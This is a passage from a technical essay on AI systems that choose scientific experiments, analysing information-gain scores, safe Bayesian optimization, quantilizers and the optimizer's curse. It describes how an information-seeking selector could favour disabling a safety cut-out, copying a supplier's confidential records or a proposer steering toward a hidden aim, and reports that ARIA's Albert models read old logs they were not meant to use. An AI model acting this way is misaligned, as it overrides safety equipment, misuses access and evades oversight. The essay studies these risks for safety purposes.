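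Experiments can also be scored by what they would reveal about a chosen set of predictions, instead of about the model's parameters. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues propose this in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* because maximizing information about parameters can favour data with little relevance to the predictions people need. Bånkestad and colleagues found that scoring by predictions moves the selected points well inside the box. If the chemist will only run the reactor between 240 and 260 degrees, targeting predictions in that range makes the selector less likely to choose 300, though it may still do so if hot runs are informative about cooler ones.

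All these corrections are meant to improve efficiency. They make dangerous experiments less common only to the extent that dangerous settings happen to be corners.

### Noise, disturbances and the measuring equipment

Pure noise earns no information gain, as with the broken sensor that read "active" at random, but it would attract a selector that looked for surprising results. Suppose the chemist can read her one-gram test with a good sensor, with $\sigma = 1$, or a bad one, with $\sigma = 10$. With $\tau = 1$, the variance of the reading is 2 for the good sensor and 101 for the bad one, so a surprise-seeker would choose the bad one. The information gains are 0.5 and 0.007 bits. The formula puts the noise in the denominator, which is why a selector that knows how noisy its instruments are keeps away from static. (It can still mistake noise for signal if the predictor misjudges the noise.)

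Because of the same denominator, suppressing disturbances also raises the score. Halving the noise raises it exactly as much as doubling the dose. Reducing noise is usually good laboratory practice, and it is why physicists put apparatus in vacuum chambers. But in the formula, anything that blurs or interrupts the measurement is a disturbance, including safety equipment and people. Suppose the reactor has an automatic cut-out that ends three runs in ten early, leaving no result, and that it trips equally often under both hypotheses. The purified-gas run then yields an expected 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.37 bits. With the cut-out disabled it yields 0.53, so a selector offered both versions will choose the one without the cut-out.

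Bengio and colleagues raised a related worry in 2025 that a question-answerer built to maximize its long-run accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. A selector that looks one experiment ahead has a weaker version of this incentive, because it gains from removing a disturbance only if that disturbance affects the run it is scoring.

They also warned that an AI designing experiments might tamper with "the sources of information gain". How worrying this is depends on the question. If the question concerns a fixed fact and the probabilities are accurate, forging a reading gains nothing. A sensor rigged to read "active" gives the same result whether the catalyst was poisoned or sintered, so it scores zero. More generally, altering a reading after the catalyst has produced it can't add information about the catalyst.

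Tampering does work in some other cases. If she asks what Friday's log entry will be, writing it in advance settles the question, much as dissolving the batch in acid did. Tampering would be even easier for a program that measured success by the drop in entropy recorded in its own database.

The lab may have no right to see some useful information. Suppose the gas supplier keeps confidential records of the sulphur in each delivery, and these records would reveal the cause of failure as reliably as the very hot run. Copying them without permission then scores 0.92 bits, the same as getting them by asking. Copying involves no forgery, and accurate probabilities don't lower its score.

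### A score that ignores harm

The score depends only on the probabilities of hypotheses and results, so fire risk itself neither raises nor lowers it. If ten of a thousand candidate experiments could start a fire, and fire risk were unrelated to how informative an experiment is, the selector would pick a dangerous experiment one time in a hundred, as often as a random draw would. But if those ten use the ten highest temperatures, and information rises with temperature, this correlation makes the selector certain to pick one of them.

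Harm can affect the score indirectly by destroying data. The very hot run had a one-in-five chance of fire. If any fire also destroys the result, the run's expected gain falls from 0.92 to 0.74 bits. That is still higher than the expected gain of the ordinary purified-gas run, which falls from 0.531 to 0.526 bits. The selector would change its choice only if the hot run's chance of fire rose above about 43 per cent, and even then only because of the risk of losing that one result. A selector that looks one step ahead doesn't count the months of later experiments that couldn't be run in a burnt laboratory.

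### Ranges and prices

The simplest remedy is to limit the range, so that a selector confined to 300 degrees won't choose 400. But when information keeps rising with temperature, the selector will usually choose the limit itself. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (2024) reports a similar pattern in engineering design, where the best solution is on or very near the boundary between feasible and infeasible designs in most practical cases. The method it proposes deliberately searches along that boundary and allows some trials on the infeasible side.

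People often set limits assuming that operators will rarely go near them. A lab with an information-seeking selector should set the limit at a temperature it would be content to use every day, with a margin for error. If the reactor drifts five degrees either side of its setting, a run set to 300 will spend about half its time above 300. The lab also has to check combinations of settings, because many early trials put several settings at their limits at once. Limiting the temperature range does nothing about the cut-out or the supplier's records.

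Another remedy is to charge for extremeness. Because information grows only logarithmically with the dose, even a small price per gram stops the climb. With $\tau = \sigma = 1$ and a price of $c$ bits per gram, the score is

$$\tfrac12 \log_2(1+x^2) - c\,x .$$

With a penalty of 0.1 bits per gram, the best dose is about 14 grams. Halving the penalty doubles the dose, so at 0.05 it is about 29 grams. A constant penalty per gram suits effects that grow steadily with the dose, such as material use and wear, but it works poorly for many hazards. If the mixture is harmless up to 20 grams and explosive above that, a penalty of 0.1 keeps the lab safe and a penalty of 0.05 doesn't, though neither value looks wrong. The chemist could instead penalize the predicted probability of an explosion, as with the fire penalty $\lambda$, but then the protection depends on how accurate the predictor is at doses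 nobody has tried.

### Safe sets

*Safe Bayesian optimization* avoids untried settings whose safety is too uncertain. The best-known method, SafeOpt, dates from 2015. Suppose the reactor wall must stay below 400 degrees, and the chemist already knows that a gas temperature of 250 is safe. A Gaussian process predicts a range of likely wall temperatures for each untried gas temperature. For 270, the range is 340 to 380, so the program may try it. For 290, the range is 360 to 430, so the program may not try it yet, even though the midpoint is below the limit. After a run at 270, the range for 290 might narrow to 365 to 390, which would add 290 to the *safe set* of temperatures the program may use.

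*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a version of SafeOpt that narrows this set to the settings that might be the best and those whose results could enlarge the safe set, then tests whichever is most uncertain. A lab that wanted information for its own sake could instead maximize expected information gain within the set.

This improves on a range because the limit moves only when evidence supports moving it. It also counteracts the attraction to boundaries. Bånkestad and colleagues note that the inflated uncertainty near boundaries, which attracts an information-seeker, also makes those regions harder to certify as safe.

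The harm check in the Scientist AI design doesn't treat ignorance this way, so an unfamiliar experiment can pass if its estimated probability of harm is low. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 using a stricter threshold when the estimate is uncertain, but they had in mind errors from too little computation. More training can reduce those errors but can't supply missing evidence, which a safe set also takes into account.

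The safety guarantees rest on assumptions that a chemist may find hard to confirm. The method in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) guarantees safety only with high probability and needs at least one setting known to be safe at the start. The method in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles many more kinds of measurement noise than the original, but it still needs that starting point and a bound on how complicated the safety function can be. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes a successor called LoSBO that replaces SafeOpt's confidence bands with a known cap on how fast the function can change. The cap is easier to understand, but the chemist still has to know it. That is difficult for ignition, because a mixture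 can warm gently for 50 degrees and then catch fire within one.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) relies less on getting the bands right in advance. After each trial, the program checks whether the trial broke the safety limit, compares this with a tolerated error rate, and adjusts its bands accordingly. This makes sense if a violation means a dropped phone call or a wasted sample, but not if a single violation destroys the laboratory.

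Safe sets also protect only against harm that someone has defined and can measure. The review lists applications to quadrotors, legged robots and a rotating pendulum, where engineers can usually say which quantity must stay within bounds. A slow leak into the groundwater or a theft of the supplier's records would not show up in the wall temperature. The method can still lead to extreme experiments, because SafeOpt deliberately tests settings that could enlarge the safe set. Over many rounds, it moves outwards as far as its evidence allows.

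### Leaving the AI out of the forecast

The remaining proposal, which Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025, addresses tampering. It would exclude such hacking from the experiment's scope and treat the AI's computations as external to the hypothetical world in which the predictor evaluates experiments. Suppose one candidate experiment would rewrite the program that stores the lab's probabilities. The hypothetical world doesn't contain that program, so the rewrite would have no effect there. It would therefore yield no information and gain no advantage in the selection.

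This seems a sound way to remove one incentive, but it covers only the computer. The sensors, the cut-out, the supplier's records and the technician are still in the hypothetical world, where interfering with them can raise the score. To rule out this interference as well, the designers have to say which actions count as hacking. The formula for information gain does not distinguish an experiment, such as opening a valve to get a cleaner reading, from tampering, such as disabling an alarm for the same purpose.

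The hypothetical world also has to be consistent with the data. Bengio and colleagues point out that if a question assumes something impossible, any probability counts as a correct answer, so their training method would no longer determine a single answer, as it is meant to. After a few years in an automated lab, the records would constantly refer to the AI's earlier proposals, which would contradict the assumption that the AI had never existed. The designers can avoid the contradiction by assuming only that the AI has no influence from now on.

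Even so, the lab will run the chosen experiment in the real world, where the computer exists. An experiment that draws enough power to shut down the computer looks harmless in a forecast that leaves the computer out. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the predictor to forecast what would happen if people saw the first copy's answer. For experiments, that second forecast would have to cover running the experiment, with the computer included.

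## How the list of candidate experiments limits the search

A selector can disable the reactor's cut-out or copy the gas supplier's records only if a person or a program has put that option on the candidate list. The list therefore limits the harm a bad score can cause, and we can calculate that limit.

### At most N times the risk of a random pick

Suppose the list contains $N$ experiments, and running experiment $i$ has a true chance $r_i$ of causing some bad event, such as a fire. If the technician picked an experiment by drawing lots, the chance of a fire would be the average,

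$$\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .$$

If the selector picks experiment $j$, the chance is $r_j$. None of these chances is negative, so $r_j$ can't be larger than all of them added together:

$$r_j \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \;=\; N\bar r .$$

The selector is therefore at most $N$ times as likely to cause a fire as the technician drawing lots. The derivation doesn't use the score, so the bound holds even for a selector designed to cause fires. The $r_i$ are the real risks rather than the predictor's estimates, so the bound would also hold if the predictor were dishonest.

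With 20 experiments and an average risk of one in a million, the selector's risk is at most one in 50,000. With a million or more experiments and the same average, the bound is at least 1, which makes it useless because no probability exceeds 1. A list of a million could contain one experiment that is certain to start a fire, and a random pick would have only a one-in-a-million chance of choosing it.

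The selector reaches the limit only if one experiment carries all the risk and happens to score best. The earlier fire example comes close. The three runs' chances of fire average 0.07, and the selector that maximized information picked the very hot run, whose chance is 2.8 times that average. The limit for that list is 3 times the average.

To use the bound, the lab also has to know the average risk, which is hard to establish when it is very small. To be 95 per cent sure that random picks start a fire less than once in a million runs, the lab would need about three million random runs without a fire. In practice the chemist would have to judge the risk from what each experiment involves, which she can do for 20 entries but not for a billion.

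The same bound applies if a program writes the list, but the comparison is then with running a single draft from that program. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves it for *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes $N$ draft answers and a scoring model picks the one it rates highest. A particular text can be selected only if it is among the $N$ drafts, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times the chance that a single draft is that text. The scoring model's error in comparing answers is therefore at most $N$ times as large on selected answers as on ordinary drafts.

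### Several rounds

Over $k$ rounds the factor becomes $N^k$. A technician drawing lots follows any particular sequence of $k$ choices with probability $1/N^k$, while a selector may follow it with certainty. The reactor responds the same way whoever chose the experiment, so no event can be more than $N^k$ times as likely with the selector as with the technician, even if the selector looks at every result before choosing again. With 20 candidate experiments, the factor is 400 after two rounds and 3.2 million after five.

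A selector can reach this limit when harm comes from a combination of experiments. Suppose one of the 20 experiments on Monday's list sends nitric acid to the waste drum, and one of the 20 on Tuesday's list sends an organic solvent there. Each is safe alone, but together they can burst the drum. Random picks would combine them one time in 400, but the selector combines them every time if each is the most informative experiment on its list.

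For many hazards, the bound is much smaller. If a random pick has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fire in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, then the selector's risk is at most 20 in a million per round. Over ten rounds, the total risk is at most one in 5,000, even though the worst-case multiplier, $20^{10}$, is about ten trillion. The waste drum breaks this condition because Monday's choice can raise the risk of a random pick on Tuesday to one in 20. Emptying the drum every evening would restore the condition. A lab that wants the smaller bound has to look for anything hazardous that carries over between rounds, including waste, reactor residues, stored files and changed settings.

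### Taking the best or sampling from the good

So far the selector has always taken the highest-scoring experiment. It could instead choose partly at random, which gives a useful bound even for a very long list.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule of this kind called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the options by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. On a list of $N$ experiments, it picks each of the top $qN$ with probability $1/(qN)$. A random draw from the whole list would pick each with probability $1/N$, so any harm is at most $1/q$ times as likely under the quantilizer, however long the list is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the examples of a factor of 10 for the top 10 per cent and 100 for the top 1 per cent.

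A selector can also pick each experiment with a probability proportional to its score. If experiment $i$ scores $s_i$ and the average score is $\bar s$, then

$$P(i) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j} = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{s_i}{\bar s},$$

so harm is at most $s_{\max}/\bar s$ times as likely as under a random draw, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest score on the list.

Suppose a list has a billion experiments whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 bit, and a random pick has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster.

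| Rule | Average score of the chosen experiment | Largest possible multiple of the average risk | Largest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0.50 bits | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| In proportion to score | 0.67 bits | 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Random pick from the top 10 per cent | 0.95 bits | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Random pick from the top 1 per cent | 0.995 bits | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Highest score | 1.00 bits | 1,000,000,000 | No limit |

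On this list, the lab would have to give up its entire guarantee to gain the last 0.005 bits. A lab with scores like these would have little reason to choose the highest-scoring experiment.

But scores needn't be spread evenly. Suppose one experiment in 100,000 yields a full bit and every other one yields 0.01 bits. A random pick from the top 1 per cent finds an informative experiment only one time in a thousand, and sampling in proportion to score does no better. To find one reliably, the quantilizer has to narrow its choice to the top 100,000th, which raises the largest possible risk to one in ten. The guarantee therefore requires giving up little information when good experiments are common, but when they are rare, it is useful only if disasters are much rarer still.

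MIRI reports Taylor's result that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee about harm. If nobody knows which experiments are harmful, all the harm could lie in any one of them, so the rule can't give any experiment more than $1/q$ times its usual probability. Within that limit, the average score is highest when the top scorers get the full allowance. For instance, sampling from the evenly spread list in proportion to the ninth power of the score has the same maximum factor of 10 as the top-10-per-cent rule, but a lower average score, 0.91 bits.

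Bengio and colleagues also chose sampling for Scientist AI. In their plan, a generator proposes experiments with a probability that increases with information gain, but they don't specify how steeply. The steepness matters because a sampler that strongly favours high scores is nearly a maximizer. They note elsewhere in their paper that changing a "temperature" setting can turn the type of network they have in mind into an approximate optimizer. We can't tell how much protection the sampling gives without knowing both that setting and the formula.

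Sampling doesn't help much against a hazard that is common on the list. In the fire example, a selector that samples in proportion to information gain has a 13 per cent chance of causing a fire in one round, compared with 20 per cent for the maximizer and 7 per cent for a random pick. It chooses the very hot run 62 per cent of the time, so it will almost certainly choose that run at least once within a few rounds.

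MIRI lists two other weaknesses of quantilizers that apply in a laboratory. One is that they behave poorly in repeated decisions, because the factors multiply. Suppose the lab has 20 experiments to choose from on each of two days. Picking from the top two gives a factor of 10 each day, and 100 over both days, since only four of the 400 possible pairs remain. If the lab instead ranks all 400 pairs in advance and draws from the best 40, the factor is only 10. This is safer, but it requires planning both days together. If the second experiment can depend on the first day's result, each plan needs a branch for every possible result, so there are many more plans to rank.

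They also behave poorly when ordinary options already tend to be very good or very bad. A lab that routinely works with explosives may accept a 1 per cent accident rate because its successes are valuable. Drawing from the top tenth of its usual experiments could raise that rate to 10 per cent, and the bound does not guarantee that successes will increase to match. In Taylor's proposal, the usual options might be actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The guarantee is relative to people's past record, so it is less useful if that record is bad.

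### What a human-written list protects

The chemist can read 20 experiments, consider what might go wrong in each, and cross some out. The list also gives her protection that no formula for information gain provides. The selector can't select disabling an alarm or stealing a record if she never lists it as an experiment, so she doesn't need a general definition of tampering.

This protection is incomplete. The chemist can list a dangerous experiment because she doesn't know it is dangerous, and the selector may prefer it for the same reason, since the most informative experiments are often the ones people know least about. She can also write an entry that hides further choices. "Let the optimization software set the temperature" is one entry, but it lets a second program search thousands of temperatures. The $N$-fold bound still holds, because a technician drawing lots might also draw that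 entry, but the average risk now includes whatever the second program does. MIRI discusses the same worry about systems that settle for a good-enough option, since one way to get a good-enough result is to build a maximizer. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if handing over the decision is rare among the usual options, but it isn't rare on the chemist's list, where it would be one entry in 20.

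The larger problem is that most scientific questions allow far too many experiments to list. Even a machine with only nine dials, each with ten settings, allows a billion combinations. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a generator instead of a list.

In such cases people usually write a rule for what counts as an experiment, such as a range for each dial, and nobody examines most of the combinations. A lab could recover some of the protection by having a program draw 20 combinations at random before the selector sees any of them. The selector's risk would then be at most 20 times that of a random combination. This guarantee is meaningful if random combinations are safe, but the selector will probably miss any rare, informative experiment.

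### What people leave off their lists

Lists written by people also miss good experiments, and some of the best evidence comes from chemistry. Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, examined published recipes and unpublished laboratory notebooks for a family of crystals and found that chemists repeatedly used a small set of ingredients and conditions. The researchers then ran randomly generated reactions and found that an ingredient's popularity didn't predict whether a reaction would succeed. Models trained on the random reactions also predicted outcomes better than models trained on a larger set of reactions chosen by people.

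So these chemists' habits narrowed the search without making success more likely. The habits may still have been reasonable, because a popular ingredient may be cheap, familiar or safe to handle. The study suggests a simple improvement, which is to add a few random entries to the human list after checking them for safety. Adding five would lengthen the chemist's list from 20 entries to 25 and raise the bound from 20 times the average risk to 25 times, though the average itself might rise.

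In physics, the searches have gone much further from human habits. The physicist Mario Krenn builds programs that search for new experimental set-ups. Krenn and Champion write in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026) that these programs have found set-ups "that no human physicists could find", including ways to produce complex quantum entanglement and designs for extremely sensitive gravitational-wave detectors. They say that physicists have since built many of the experiments in laboratories. A human-written list would presumably have left out these set-ups.

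This is Krenn's account of his own research, and "could find" is a stronger claim than "had not found". His programs also look for an arrangement that produces a specified effect, whereas the chemist's selector looks for the run that best separates two explanations. Still, working experiments that physicists hadn't thought of are good evidence that the list of candidates can limit a search.

Proposals are harder to review when a lab lets a machine write the list. In the same account, Krenn and Champion say that people usually need weeks to understand why one of the machine's designs works. A reviewer who needed weeks for each proposal could hardly check 20 of them before every round, so approval would either delay the experiments or become a formality.

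Krenn's group found a partial solution with Theseus, a later program they introduced in 2021. It represents optical experiments as graphs and removes every part that a design doesn't need. People can usually understand the results immediately. In one case the researchers saw why a design worked and extended it to a more general kind of entanglement. A chemist could similarly ask for a generator that only proposes experiments in a simple, standard form. This would exclude some good experiments, but many fewer than writing every entry by hand would. Understanding why an experiment works helps in judging whether it is safe, but doesn't establish that it is.

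### When a language model writes the list

Recent systems often use a language model to propose candidate experiments. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that still uses a separate rule for the final choice. A small language model generates many possible explanations of the data so far. A larger one turns them into a leading hypothesis, some alternatives and a set of regions to search for a useful experiment. A program then picks, from those regions, the experiment for which the hypotheses' predictions differ most. Once the leading hypothesis is stable enough, the program switches to experiments that refine it.

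Kabra and colleagues tested the system on 57 simulated enzyme problems, in which it had to recover a hidden formula for the reaction rate. Each experiment sets seven quantities, such as temperature, acidity and the concentration of an inhibitor, so even ten levels of each would give ten million possible experiments. On the hard problems, conventional Bayesian experimental design recovered none of the formulas, while the new system recovered 43 per cent. They suggest that the conventional method failed because its fixed set of candidate formulas didn't cover the unusual ones. If so, the list of hypotheses limited the search, and someone checking only the list of experiments could miss that.

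Over all 57 problems the gap was small, at 20 formulas against 18 (35 per cent against 32). The conventional method must therefore have done better on the easy and medium problems combined. A human-written list seems to work well when it includes the right answer. The simulations had no noise, and the main language model was GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind current systems, so the results are weak evidence of how well a stronger proposer would do.

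In this arrangement, the language model may be the real selector. Suppose there are a billion possible experiments, the model proposes 20, and a fixed, readable formula picks one. Narrowing a billion experiments to one takes 29.9 bits of choice, of which the model supplies 25.6 and the formula 4.3. By this measure, about six-sevenths of the selection depends on a criterion that nobody can read.

A proposer can also steer the choice within its list. If it lists the very hot run alongside 19 repeats of yesterday's run, any rule that seeks information will choose the hot run. A proposer that also writes the hypotheses can steer more subtly. To get a run at 400 degrees, it could add a hypothesis in which the catalyst behaves oddly at 400, and the rule would choose that run because the hypotheses predict different results there. In both cases, someone auditing the rule would find it working perfectly.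 The $N$-fold bound wouldn't help much, since it only limits the chance of harm to 20 times what it would be if the lab ran one of the model's drafts at random, and if the model is steering, those drafts may already be dangerous.

The fixed rule still matters. It won't choose a dull experiment over a more informative one on the same list, so a proposer with a hidden aim has to find an experiment that both serves the aim and scores well. One can test how much the rule contributes by keeping the proposer and replacing the rule with a random draw. If the lab runs much the same experiments and learns much the same things, the proposer was making the choices. Kabra and colleagues ran a related test. When they removed the step that uses disagreement between hypotheses to choose experiments, performance fell substantially on all three of their benchmarks, so the rule contributed a lot in their system.

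Other systems have no such rule to remove. The British research funding agency ARIA built one called Albert, which it describes in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). A language model acting as "Theorist" writes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, each with an experiment to test it. Another, the "Director", chooses which to test next and decides when to stop, and a "Technician" carries out the experiment. What counts as "most useful" depends on how the Director's model interprets its instructions. Language models therefore both list the experiments and choose among them, and the chemist would have no line of code where the score could be read or edited.

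Albert works only in virtual worlds with invented scientific laws, where it has three to six simulated instruments. With GPT-5.5, it found all five hidden rules of the chemistry world. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, it found at most three of the five with either of the two leading models tested.

An early problem with Albert shows that a system may have options that aren't on the written list. When logs from previous attempts were visible, the models sometimes tried to read them instead of working out the rules from new experiments. ARIA comments that this is not irrational for the model, because old logs are useful evidence. Reading them also takes much less effort than running experiments, as with the gas supplier's confidential records. Reading the logs was not a listed option, but the system's file permissions allowed it. ARIA responded by isolating the runs and restricting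 their memory. A lab that wants to limit a system to a list of 20 experiments similarly has to make sure that the system can do nothing else.

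## How selection finds the predictor's mistakes

Even if every experiment on the list is permitted, the selector ranks them by the predictor's scores, some of which are wrong. Choosing the highest score tends to select an experiment whose score is too high.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose the chemist has ten experiments that would each yield 0.3 bits. The predictor's scores are off by about 0.1 bits, too high as often as too low. The selector picks the experiment with the highest score, which on average is 0.45 bits, but the chemist gains only 0.3 bits from running it. This overestimate is the *optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006).

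Each score in the example is right on average, so the bias comes entirely from choosing. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The selector takes the experiment with the highest score, so the chosen experiment scores at least as high as the truly best one, while its true value is at most as high. Its score therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best experiment's score exceeds its own. For the best experiment that excess averages zero, so the chosen experiment's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

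If the experiments are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the size of the effect depends only on how many experiments there are:

| Number of experiments | Average overstatement of the winner | Apparent value of a 0.3-bit experiment if $s = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 $s$ | 0.39 bits |
| 10 | 1.5 $s$ | 0.45 bits |
| 100 | 2.5 $s$ | 0.55 bits |
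| 1,000 | 3.2 $s$ | 0.62 bits |
| 10,000 | 3.9 $s$ | 0.69 bits |

The curse weakens when the options really differ, because the best one then often wins on merit. With three options whose true values are one error size apart, the highest score belongs to the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the average overstatement is 0.54 $s$. (The 2006 paper gave 0.22 $s$, an error that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.)

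A choice can be good even when its score is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, points out that the winner's estimate is biased upwards, but that someone who picks the truly best option loses nothing by the choice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much of the winner's lead is real when the scores contain some error. If half of the variance in the scores is error, then on average half of the winner's lead over the field is real. An experiment selected for information therefore yields less than predicted, but usually more than one picked at random.

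### A harm check with one miss in a hundred

The harm check also relies on the predictor's estimates, and errors there are more serious. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 experiments would do serious damage. The check passes all the harmless ones and has a 1 per cent chance of missing each harmful one, independently of the others. On average, one harmful experiment gets through along with the 9,900 harmless ones.

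A technician who draws lots among the experiments that passed will pick a harmful one about once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that the selector takes the most informative experiment, and that the 100 harmful experiments are also the 100 most informative. If even one of them has slipped through, it is at the top of the list. The chance of that is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63 .$$

| Chance that the check misses a harmful experiment | Risk when drawing lots | Risk when taking the most informative |
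|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 in 10,000 | 63 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 per cent |

The selector's risk would fall to one in 10,000 only if the check missed no more than one in a million harmful experiments. If the list grew to 100,000 experiments, 1,000 of them harmful, the technician's risk would stay the same, but the selector would be almost certain to run a harmful one.

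These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the harmful experiments outrank all others. If 100 harmless experiments were just as informative, the two kinds would be mixed at random at the top of the list, and the selector's risk would fall from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The example also overstates how well the check works, because it uses the same miss rate everywhere. Experiments tend to be informative where data are thin, which is also where the predictor is likely to get hazards wrong. If it missed 5 per cent of these harmful experiments instead of 1 per cent, the selector's risk would be over 99 per cent.

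In the mental-health chatbot example, independent errors made a run of 10,000 mistakes practically impossible. Here, independent errors make it likely that the predictor is wrong about at least one of the 100 experiments and that a search will find that mistake. If all the mistakes instead came from one blind spot, which one predictor in a hundred has, the selector's risk would be 1 per cent.

Reading the chosen experiment's harm estimate doesn't protect the chemist, because a harmful experiment passes only when its estimate is too low. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* works through a similar case, in which developers adopt a change to an AI system only if their measurements show an improvement. Suppose each change makes the system worse by an amount $e$, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of $e$. The error averages zero over all such changes, but 1.53$e$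 over those the developers adopt. So the harmful changes they adopt look, on average, like improvements of about half of $e$.

### What the safety argument assumes

The 2026 bound on dangerous predictors by Bengio and colleagues covers harms that require many coordinated errors. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, and a laboratory fire can result from one experiment and one wrong estimate. In the example, the errors aren't coordinated and the predictor has no goal, but the selector still picks the experiment where the error matters.

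The bound relies on dangerous predictors being rare. It would therefore be useless if we called a predictor dangerous whenever its errors would lead the selector to run a harmful experiment. In the example, 63 per cent of predictors with that error rate would meet this definition.

Bengio and colleagues also have a separate argument that the predictor will be accurate. It rests on their Assumption 4.13, which concerns $\lambda_n$ (lambda), the distribution of questions that the predictor meets in use. If $Q_t$ is the predictor after $t$ steps of training and $P_n$ is the posterior, they assume that

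$$\lambda_n\big(\{(x,y) : |Q_t(y\mid x) - P_n(y\mid x)| > \delta_t\}\big) \to 0$$

for some error margin $\delta_t$ that itself shrinks to zero. In words, the share of questions with an appreciable error goes to zero as training continues. They prove from this that confident mistakes become rare too, such as cases where the predictor puts the chance of harm below 1 per cent and the posterior puts it above 2 per cent.

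The 10,000-candidate example very nearly meets this standard. On average, one of the lab's 10,000 harm estimates is seriously wrong, so 99.99 per cent are fine. But the lab acts on a wrong estimate 63 per cent of the time. The overall error rate is a poor guide to whether the estimate that decides which experiment runs is wrong.

Another problem arises if the search uses the predictor's answers to decide which experiments to ask about next. The search then asks increasingly about experiments that the predictor overrates. The assumption treats $\lambda_n$ as fixed while the predictor improves, but with such a search $\lambda_n$ would change with the predictor.

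Both points are inferences from the wording of the assumption, and Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate them. They call the guarantee "distributional" and accept that the predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions after any finite amount of training. They compare this to established theories that fail when experiments test them under new conditions. A selector that maximizes information gain will often choose such experiments.

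They could reply that, as they say in their paper, they expect the predictor to approach the posterior on each individual question as training resources grow. On a fixed list of 10,000 experiments, every estimate would eventually be accurate, and no search could find an appreciable error. I think this is correct in the limit, but a lab still wouldn't know how much training a list of a given length requires. They also require training to give appreciable weight to questions about harm. This should lower the miss rate, although the table shows how low that rate may need to be.

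### Experiments on searching a learned model

Engineers have studied this problem as *offline model-based optimization*. A program has to find a good design using only a fixed set of past results. It trains a model to predict how good any design would be, then searches for the design with the highest prediction. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) observe in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that it is easy to find a design that "fools" the model.

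Trabucco and colleagues compared methods on seven tasks, including shaping a robot's body and writing a DNA sequence that binds to certain proteins. In the plain method, a neural network learned from the fixed data, and a program repeatedly adjusted designs in whichever direction raised the network's prediction. They also tried using several networks, taking either the average prediction or the lowest. Each method submitted its 128 most promising designs. They measured the true quality of each design and reported the best score, averaged over eight trials.

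| Task | Best design in the data | Plain search | Average of several networks | Lowest of several networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ant" robot body | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| "D'Kitty" robot body | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Superconducting material | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DNA sequence | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On the Ant task, the network learned from 25,009 designs, each with 60 adjustable dimensions, but the search still ended with a robot about half as good as the best one in the data. On five of the seven tasks, though, plain search found a better design than any in the data, so a search doesn't always exploit errors. *Design-Bench* (2022), which describes a set of such tasks, also reports that simple methods do comparatively well.

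Counting only the best of 128 proposed robot designs is reasonable because engineers can discard the other 127. Finding the best of 128 laboratory experiments this way would mean running all of them, including any dangerous ones.

More recent work explains when the search fails. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) finds that the main source of error is the mismatch between the training data and the near-best designs, and that accurate prediction alone isn't enough for the search to succeed. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes how errors build up as the search moves away from the data. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) reports that success depends critically on whether the model is reliable at the designs the search visits.

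*Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) comes closest to the worry about Assumption 4.13. It says the optimizer "changes the effective query distribution", because it tends to select designs that are rare or absent in the training data and have prediction errors in their favour. This supports the inference that a search shifts the questions towards those the predictor gets wrong, though the paper's models are much simpler than the one Bengio and colleagues propose.

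The chemist has an advantage over these programs because she learns the outcome of each experiment before choosing the next, while they get no new results during their search. An inflated information score can mislead her for a day, but the experiment's result can then improve the predictor. An underestimated hazard also gets corrected, but only after it causes an accident.

### Averaging and pessimism

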